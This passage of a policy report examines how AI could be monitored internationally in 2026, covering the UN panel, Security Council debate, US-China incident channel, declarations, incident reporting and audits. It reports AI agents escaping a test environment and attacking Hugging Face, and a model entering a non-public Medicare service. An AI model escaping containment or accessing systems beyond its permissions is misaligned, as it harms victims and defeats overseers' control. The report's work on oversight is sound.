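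The warning about safeguards compares two trends. It supports more oversight in general but doesn't establish that a particular developer's safeguards are inadequate. A hospital deciding whether to renew its contract would still need a test of its own system.

The Panel also criticised the evidence governments now use, saying that they are making consequential decisions based on sources that change quickly, often conflict and do not necessarily reflect local realities. This last point may be the report's most useful for monitoring. If most published tests are in English and come from a few rich countries, a scientific assessment of those tests will have the same gaps.

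The speed of AI progress makes the Panel's job harder. The Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The next annual report is due to inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the trend holds, complexity will grow by a factor of between 2.7 (2^(10/7)) and 5.7 (2^(10/4)) in that time. The thematic briefs can shorten the wait, but only for the subjects the Panel chooses.

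### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the Panel released its report. The Dialogue is the political forum where the Panel's scientists present their findings and governments discuss them with companies, researchers and civil society.

Its first co-chairs wrote in their September summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). These are large gaps for international monitoring, because they leave open which systems to watch, which harms to look for and who does the work.

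The NYU Center on International Cooperation credits the co-chairs with keeping every member state on board, which took careful political handling. A co-chairs' summary makes this easier because governments don't have to agree to each sentence, but for the same reason nobody can later hold a government to it.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state, though any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

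According to Stanciuc, Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents from leading companies had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them, international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, and a licence requirement for frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice, because they had said they would slow down if they could.

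Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. According to Xinhua, he also asked for fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Xinhua did not report him saying who should judge that evidence.

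Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to asking for verification. He first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

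Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke as the victim of July's attack and suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He was the speaker most critical of the mood in the room, and warned against science-fiction imagery and decisions driven by fear.

Governments would have to do very different things to meet these requests. Common standards require experts to agree on a method. Incident notices require a definition of an incident and someone to receive them. Verifying commitments requires access to models and records, and for most frontier developers only the American or Chinese government could compel that access. No existing UN body could carry out Amodei's second proposal.

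Companies may have self-interested reasons to request supervision, since rules they help write could suit them or burden smaller rivals. Bengio acknowledged a widespread suspicion that the warnings are a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had validated the behaviour he described. That addresses doubts about the incidents, but it doesn't show that the companies' preferred remedies are right.

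### The American and Chinese positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

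The administration gave reasons for this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, complaining that many international efforts promote burdensome regulations and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Washington would rather set standards in practice, by having other countries adopt American technology. A government with that strategy has little to gain from a UN body that reports flaws in American AI to the countries it hopes will buy it.

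The United States objects to governance by international bodies, but not to every exchange of information. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but open to working more closely with other countries on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September, the United States also reached a narrow arrangement with China on AI incidents. An American administration might accept a duty to notify if the notice went to another government rather than a UN office.

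China supports the UN's role much more warmly. At the September meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). On 24 November he urged the Council to support the UN as the main channel for global technology governance, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, put up technological barriers and incite confrontation between blocs (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

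None of this commits China to allowing inspections of Chinese developers. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is encouraging but far from consent. In the same November speech, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs. He was probably thinking of export controls, but Chinese officials could raise the same principle against foreign auditors. China also gives up little by favouring the UN while the United States is certain to block anything strong.

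Russia's deputy ambassador said more explicitly that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. By contrast, the French foreign minister wanted states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when Britain takes the chair next year, aiming for a single set of global standards.

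A Security Council resolution that creates inspectors is out of reach for now because the United States and Russia both hold vetoes. Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". Interest in AI has grown there, with 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate mentioning it, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

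### Criticisms of the Panel

Some of the Panel's members work for technology companies, and critics can reasonably ask how they will judge their employers' products. CADE describes the members as independent of governments, companies and institutions, but those who work for companies are still paid by them while serving in a personal capacity. As safeguards, members must declare conflicts of interest, and the resolution allows no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. In a group of 40, that limit should keep any one company from steering the conclusions. Excluding industry altogether would remove some of the people who know how developers build and test these systems.

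Other commitments may cause more trouble than salaries. Bengio co-chairs a panel that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, yet he asked the Security Council for licensing and for agreements on AI that is safe by design. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build such AI, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. He has no obvious financial stake in the outcome, and a scientist who joins a panel still has a right to an opinion. But a government that dislikes the Panel's findings can cite his speech to the Council and dismiss them as advocacy. The Panel could protect itself by making clear whenever a co-chair is speaking in a personal capacity.

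The appointment process could expose the Panel's members to political pressure. The Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them, so a scientist who hopes for a second term has some reason not to offend large states. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote gives the Panel legitimacy in most of the world but very little in the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

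The Panel is better protected from government editing than its best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which ties them to the text but lets them weaken it. The AI Panel's resolution sets out no such procedure, so its scientists can write more freely, but governments can more easily ignore them. Fudan's analysts praise the Panel for reaching a high degree of consensus on core issues in a very short time. That is an achievement, though experts agree most quickly on points that few of them disputed to begin with.

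The most serious criticism of the Panel is that it can assess evidence but cannot check it. When a developer reports that its safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, the Panel can compare the figure with other studies and point out weaknesses in the method, but it cannot rerun the attacks. Defenders can answer that nobody designed the Panel as an inspectorate, and that the UN would have got no panel at all if they had. That seems historically accurate. Inspectors also need an agreed account of which measurements are meaningful, and the Panel is well placed to supply one. But governments could easily treat an annual report as proof that someone is watching the developers, when the Panel is only reading what the developers and a small number of outside testers chose to publish.

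### Who collects the data and who analyses it

Better analysis can't make up for selective evidence. Suppose developers run 100 safety tests in a year and 20 of them reveal a serious problem. If they publish 90% of the clean results and 30% of the bad ones, the public record contains 72 clean results and 6 bad ones. The apparent rate of serious problems is 6 out of 78, or about 8%, when the true rate is 20%. Running ten times as many tests would leave the bias unchanged and make the wrong figure look more precise.

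The UN could therefore improve monitoring more by changing who collects the evidence than by enlarging the Panel. The main options are these.

| Who collects | Who analyses | Main strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers, who publish what they choose | The Panel | It exists already and needs no new powers. | Bad results stay private. |
| National authorities, using their own laws | The Panel or a team of visiting experts | The collector can compel answers. | A state protects its own companies, or has no authority able to collect. |
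| A UN office that writes to companies directly | The same office | Every company answers the same questions. | Companies can refuse, and the United States would object. |
| National AI institutes that test models | The institutes together, with the Panel drawing on their results | The collectors understand the tests. | Few countries have such institutes, and developers can withhold access. |
| Hospitals, welfare agencies and their regulators | National researchers, with the Panel comparing countries | The evidence includes harm to actual people. | Definitions differ, and many deployers keep no usable records. |

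Having the Panel both collect and analyse information would probably damage it. Its members have other jobs, and developers would become more careful about talking to scientists who could later accuse them of a breach. A UN office that did both would avoid that problem, but it would need legal powers that the governments hosting the main developers show no sign of granting.

Climate policy suggests a better division of labour. States compile their own inventories of greenhouse gas emissions using methods written by the IPCC, and teams of experts review them. For AI, national authorities would similarly collect data under their own laws, and the Panel would set out how to measure an error rate or classify an incident so that figures from Kenya and Canada are comparable. Writing such methods might need the General Assembly's approval, because the Panel's present mandate is to assess evidence,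 but it would still be much easier to agree on than an inspectorate.

The comparison has a weakness, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and from satellites but have no similar check on what happens inside a developer's servers. A dishonest national report would therefore be harder to catch. Splitting the work also means that an analyst who finds a gap can't fill it directly. A modest remedy would be to let the Panel put questions to national authorities and publish any that go unanswered.

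A state without a technical regulator has no returns to send, and UNESCO's readiness assessments could show which states need help first. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the present patchwork of standards can create or worsen cross-border harm, and that a central coordinating mechanism could reduce the risk. The UN can coordinate definitions without inspecting anyone.

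### What governments must decide in 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides holding a meeting and summarising it, they must run consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

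Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when all UN members are next due to reconsider what they promised in 2024. That makes the review the natural place to add a commitment on monitoring. Members could realistically agree on a definition of an AI incident, since Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked the Council for some form of incident reporting. A mandate to verify anything would be much harder to obtain, because even a draft affirming the UN's role in convening talks split a General Assembly committee in November.

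António Guterres, who has pressed hardest for a global framework, leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will have four months before the Dialogue, and the co-chairs will then have about four more months to turn what governments say there into proposals the review can adopt.

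## Collecting declarations and incident reports

Companies and governments already write several kinds of report about AI. A declaration is a statement that a developer, deployer or state makes about its own AI activity, usually on a schedule. An incident report describes a particular event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Both cost far less than an inspection because nobody has to visit a site. But readers have to trust whoever wrote them unless they can check them against another record.

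### The Hiroshima reports

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. At first, outsiders had no way to tell who was following it. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring its use, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025.

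Organisations answer in their own words. The first version had seven parts, covering how they assess risks, how they manage risks and protect their systems, what they publish, how they handle incidents, how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund and what they do for wider human interests. The OECD publishes the reports and encourages yearly updates. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD stresses that listing an organisation neither endorses nor certifies it.

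Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies as early participants, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the 13 are Japanese and none is Chinese. By May 2026, more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the questionnaire, according to OECD (2026).

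That month the OECD also launched a streamlined second version, meant for smaller firms and deployers as well as large developers. A company that adapts someone else's model for hospitals could now reasonably take part. However, a form short enough for a ten-person firm may collect too little from a frontier developer.

The OECD published a favourable analysis of the first answers in September 2025. According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The OECD also announced that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. This claim goes further than the evidence supports, because the analysts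 relied on the companies' descriptions of themselves.

An observatory at the Mexican university UDLAP summarised the recommendations of a less flattering review. The reviewers wanted more structured guidance so that readers could compare reports, and tighter instructions for open-ended questions. They also wanted more openness about auditing, to separate what companies had done from what they intended to do. UDLAP's account is second-hand, but one would expect these problems from a form that lets each company choose what to emphasise.

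A voluntary form with open questions puts candid companies at a disadvantage, and companies will notice this before their second report. Suppose two companies describe how they test for dangerous capabilities. One writes, "We conduct rigorous testing at appropriate stages." The other writes that 12 people spent 600 hours testing the current version, found nine ways round its safeguards and fixed seven before release. The second company looks worse because it has admitted that two were not fixed, even though the first may have done almost no testing.

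### EU and Council of Europe duties

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or after they learn that it will. They must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the EU market. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

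Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, makes states report instead of companies. Each party must explain, within two years of joining and periodically after that, how it applies the convention to its public authorities and to private companies. A report could therefore cover the welfare agency's fraud software. The convention leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national-security work, and mostly excludes research on systems that nobody has yet released. (The Council's method for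 assessing a single system's impact is a tool for auditors.)

| | Hiroshima framework | EU Act and code of practice | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any organisation that volunteers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | States that have joined |
| Who reads it | Anyone | The AI Office, mostly in confidence | The other parties |
| When | Yearly updates encouraged | Before release, with later updates | Within two years of joining, then periodically |
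| Consequence of a missing report | None | A possible fine, if the developer has breached the Act | Criticism from other parties |
| Legal status | Voluntary | The Act is binding and enforceable; signing the code is voluntary | A treaty that needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only states that ratify |

At least three of those five ratifications must come from members of the Council. Ratification has been slow, and a signature alone creates no duty to report.

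The AI Office gets the most useful reports of the three, but a regulator in Kenya has no access to them. Publishing them in full would expose trade secrets and perhaps weaknesses that attackers could use. A government buying a model can more simply require in the contract that the developer provide a copy of its EU report with the sensitive parts removed. Small buyers would have more success if they asked together.

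### Notice before training

A report that arrives just before release comes too late to influence training. The advance-notice scheme from the UN Scientific Advisory Board starts earlier, with the cloud provider as a second source. Step by step, it could work like this:

1. The developer estimates how much compute it will use and notifies its government or an international body.
2. The authority records who will train the model, where, when and on what scale.
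3. The developer orders the chips, and the cloud provider checks that the authority has received the notice before granting access.
4. When training ends, the authority compares the developer's estimate with the provider's usage records.

The board outlines the first three steps, and the fourth is a natural extension. Governments could turn the system into a licensing scheme by requiring developers to register before they can use large clusters. The board compares the provider's role to those of airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which verify their customers' identities. It considers the system technically feasible but does not discuss the politics.

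The provider has to know what an unusually large order looks like. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes:

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips, an order no provider would overlook. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs about 3,200. If the developer split it evenly among four providers, each would see an order for about 800 chips, which looks like ordinary business. Splitting a run slows training and complicates the engineering, but a developer that wanted to hide might accept those drawbacks. To detect such a run, the authority would have to add up orders across providers, and the providers would need a shared way to identify customers who use several company names.

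The system is weakest where the developer owns the data centre. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips, so it would be confirming its own notice. A financial stake in the developer can also weaken a provider's independence. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it. For these developers, the authority would need evidence from chip sales or devices inside the data centre.

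The United States briefly had a simpler version. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, so an international system would need a lower one and a procedure for changing it. It would also need a firmer legal basis than an executive order, which a new president can revoke.

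### How declarations fail

A developer rarely needs to lie on a declaration. It can leave things out, describe an old version or answer a slightly different question.

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | "We test our models extensively" | A form that requires the date, the version, the hours spent and the number of problems found |
| Selective disclosure | The developer reports only the tests that the model passed | A list of planned tests, filed before anyone runs them |
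| Outdated answer | The report describes a version that the developer has since replaced | The version number that customers' software receives |
| Understated compute | The developer reports half of its chip-hours | The cloud provider's invoices, or electricity records |
| Untested promise | A policy exists, but nobody follows it | Staff interviews, internal logs or a later incident |
| Silence | The developer sends nothing | A public list of the companies that were asked |

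Medical researchers use the same remedy for selective disclosure. They register a trial before it begins, so others can see when a result is missing. AI developers invent new tests as they go along, but they could file the main tests in advance and add the others later with a date.

A second record is most useful when its keeper has different interests from the keeper of the first. A cloud provider wants to bill for every chip-hour, so its invoices are a good check on a developer that wants to report fewer. They would do little to expose a developer that exaggerates its computing power to impress investors if the provider also wants to appear busy. Comparing a company's Hiroshima report with its system card is an even weaker check, because the same department may have written both.

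Penalties deter companies from omitting information only if somebody is likely to find the omission. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion is considering leaving a bad test result out of its EU report. The maximum fine would be €600 million. If the company puts the chance of discovery at 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, and a launch delay might easily cost more than that. Doubling the chance of discovery would deter the company as much as doubling the fine, and would probably meet less political resistance.

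Declarations are worth collecting even when no penalty is attached. They create a dated record of a company's account, which an employee, a journalist or a court can later compare with what happened. Investors and customers can also sometimes sue over false public statements under ordinary law. But a government should not assume that a report has been checked because it has been filed.

### What counts as an incident

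Incident reports can help show whether a declaration was true. If a developer declares that its test environments are sealed and an agent later gets out of one, the report of that event is better evidence about the seal than the declaration was. Countries can pool such evidence only if they count the same kinds of events as incidents.

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to an incident an AI hazard. An agent that escapes into another part of its developer's network and damages nothing is therefore a hazard. A scheme that collected only incidents would miss this event, even though it may be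 the best available warning of a future incident.

In 2025 the OECD followed this with a common reporting framework of 29 fields in eight groups. The fields include the date, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and details of the data and the model. Only some of them are compulsory. Governments and companies can adopt the framework as a template, but nobody has to send the OECD a completed form.

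The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles for events that seem to involve AI and to group the articles about each event. A developer can't keep an event off the list by refusing to report it, but journalists have to learn about the event and think it worth a story. The monitor will catch a celebrity deepfake within hours, but it will probably never catch software that misreads X-rays at a rural clinic. A rise in the number of entries may be due to more harm, more use of AI or just more interest among editors.

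Declarations and incident reports can both miss harm that builds up slowly. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare-benefit claims for closer checks, as part of a system that wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal became major national news only years later, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The officials involved would not have seen an incident on any single day in 2014. The OECD's definition of an incident covers a series of events, but the agency needs the regular error counts described earlier to notice such a series.

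An analyst who has both kinds of list can roughly estimate how many incidents appear on neither. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year, the media monitor lists 60, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitor therefore caught 30% of the incidents that companies reported. If the lists were independent, it would also have caught about 30% of all incidents, so the total would be about 60 / 0.3 = 200, although the two lists together contain only 88. The true total is probably higher, because dramatic incidents are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. The estimate also excludes events that neither companies nor journalists could detect.

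### The incident channel between the United States and China

Some incidents could cause trouble between states before anyone has assessed the damage. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told reporters that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents. A journalist asked China's foreign ministry to confirm this on 24 September, but its spokesman referred the question to other departments, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026). Both governments confirmed the agreement after their leaders' summit in Washington. *U.S.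 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements, in which each government promises a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

By 17 November neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Either country could therefore still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

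Chinese commentators have identified much the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for China and the United States to agree on which events each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to do so. It argues that the two countries first need a common definition of a major risk. The consequences of failing to report would be the hardest to settle, because neither government has shown any wish to accept penalties from the other.

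On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had been less eager before the September summit, when he wrote that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

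It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. On 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption above Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. If specialists did hold a separate session, it left no clear public result. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet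 again at the G20 in Miami in December.

Even through a well-staffed channel, governments can share only what they know. If a developer doesn't tell the US government about an escaped agent, the government has nothing to pass on. Governments may also hesitate to share what they do know, because a warning reveals what their companies' models can do. The case for warning anyway is strongest when an agent is already inside the other country's systems, since investigators there may find it and draw their own conclusions.

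### A report on the July 2026 incident

The July escape of OpenAI's agents, which ended in the attack on Hugging Face, shows what an incident report would need. The main fields might look like this.

| Field | What it would contain | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the activity began, and whether it is still going on | Both companies |
| System | The model and version behind the agents, and whether customers use it too | OpenAI |
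| Intended task | Work inside a closed test environment | OpenAI |
| What happened | The agents left the environment, coordinated with one another and entered another company's systems | Both companies |
| People affected | Hugging Face, and any users whose data or models the agents reached | Hugging Face |
| Known harm | What the agents viewed, copied, changed or disabled, and how sure the investigators are | Both companies |
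| Response | What stopped the agents, and whether OpenAI has paused similar tests | OpenAI |
| Evidence | Preserved logs, including the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline | Both companies |
| Contact | A named person who can answer at any hour | Both companies |

No single company could complete the form, because a victim may see an intrusion without realising that an AI agent caused it, and a developer may see an agent leave without knowing where it went. The form should therefore let either company start a report and the other add to it. Exact details of how the agents got out should go in a restricted annex for the people who have to fix the weakness that let them out.

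The first notice of an incident should require only the time of the incident, the system involved, the people affected and a contact. If OpenAI had waited to report until it understood the harm, it might have waited for months. In late September, Fortune was still publishing new findings about OpenAI's rogue agents, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

Existing rules would have sent the report to different places at different speeds.

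| Recipient | Deadline | Would the July case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None specific to AI | It was the victim, so it needed to know first. |
| EU AI Office, under the code of practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if the model was already on the EU market. A model still in testing is a harder case. |
| California's emergency services office, under SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Apparently not, given McCandlish's remark about the law's compute threshold. |
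| China, through the new channel | None announced | The channel did not exist in July, and it still has no public threshold. |
| OECD, under its common framework | None | It fits the definition of an incident, but nobody had to report it. |

The EU code also sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Every deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the agents start on a Monday and the developer traces the activity to its model on Wednesday of the following week, the five-day limit expires the next Monday, two weeks after the first action.

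That would have been slow in July. Hugging Face's timeline covers five days and averages about 147 actions an hour, so the whole intrusion could have ended before the five-day reporting period began. A better rule would require the developer to warn the victim within hours of suspecting that its system was involved, and to send regulators a short notice within a day. This would produce some false alarms. These would do little harm if the first notice is confidential and the developer can withdraw it, though a regulator that receives hundreds of notices will need staff to sort them.

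An Australian case raises the question of who else should be told about an incident. During an internal exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September, about three months after it happened, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Officials may have known for some of that time. But neither the EU's deadlines nor a channel between the US and China would have required anyone to tell the Australian government, even though it owned the system.

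## Auditing developers and deployed systems

Companies and agencies control what goes into the declarations and incident reports they write. An audit takes away some of that control by letting an outsider examine their systems and records. The steps are to set the scope and criteria, get access, run tests, reach a conclusion, publish it and follow up. Early mistakes are hard to fix later because tests can't make up for records the auditor never saw.

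The audit methods that could work across borders come from different professions. Brundage and colleagues wrote theirs for audits of frontier developers. The work was led by AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits. *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a 2020 guide by the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, is for public auditors who examine government agencies. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets rules for the firms that certify organisations against it.

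Two other methods focus on the people a particular system affects. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, from 2024, assesses effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The World Health Organization and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ran a joint group from 2018 to 2023 that developed audits for health AI.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent scientific body, asked 16 experts what a global framework for auditing AI would need. They came from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities, and some specialised in data journalism or indigenous peoples' rights over data. IPIE's *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (2024) and the fuller *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) both say that current audits rarely involve independent auditors, provide enough evidence or account for global impacts.

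### Setting the scope

An audit can mislead its readers even when it is accurate about everything the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

- The auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product and misses a riskier model that only staff use.
- Engineers relax a filter or add a tool after the audit, although the model underneath stays the same.
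- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together, for example when an agent chains several tools over a long task.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They leave out slower changes, such as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI, but don't object to others auditing those.

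The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does embedded evaluations and so stands to gain from this view, but the July escape, which began in a test environment, supports the argument.

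Audits of ordinary systems usually have a narrower scope. The audit offices' guide covers one system in one agency, from the decision to use machine learning through to daily operation. Under HUDERIA, assessors first examine the setting and consult the people in it, then rate possible harms. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment is a similar process for public buyers. The WHO and ITU group looked at one health tool at a time, for a stated medical purpose.

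ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide which parts of its business its AI management system covers. A company could certify only the division that makes its hospital software, then display the certificate on a website selling its other products. Buyers should therefore check the certificate's stated scope first.

### Choosing criteria that a system can fail

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough for an audit. They propose that auditors work from laws, industry practice and the company's own safety policies, and add expert criteria where those are insufficient. Criteria from outside the company matter most when its own policies commit it to little.

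ISO/IEC 42001 adds little here because its requirements concern management. An organisation must have an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, assign responsibilities, check its own work and correct problems, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. A welfare agency could hold a valid certificate while its software wrongly flags far more people in one ethnic group than another, as long as the agency had assessed that risk and followed its own procedures for handling it.

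Public auditors have a firmer basis for their judgements because they can hold an agency to data-protection law, equal-treatment law and ordinary rules on sound administration. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all of its basic requirements. The problems in the other six included poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and weak protection against unauthorised access. This result suggests that the criteria were demanding enough to be useful, although nine systems are too few to draw many conclusions about the whole government.

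HUDERIA's assessors rate a possible harm by its severity, the number of people it would affect, its reversibility and its likelihood. There is no pass mark. This suits deciding whether to introduce a system, when managers can still change the design, but two assessors could rate the same welfare software differently without either being clearly wrong.

The WHO and ITU group's framework for health tools covers bias, robustness and interpretability (whether people can understand why a tool gave its answer). In *ML4H Auditing* (2020), Luis Oala and colleagues applied it to tools for diabetic eye disease, Alzheimer's disease and leukaemia. They concluded that auditors had to adapt the checks closely to each case. An international body could therefore agree on the questions for all health AI, but specialists would have to set the thresholds for each disease.

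The best combination for the welfare agency is probably a management standard and a numerical limit, such as the rule considered earlier that no group's rate of wrongful flags may exceed 1.25 times another's. Auditors would use the limit to determine whether the agency has a problem and the standard to assess whether it could notice and fix one.

### How much access buys how much confidence

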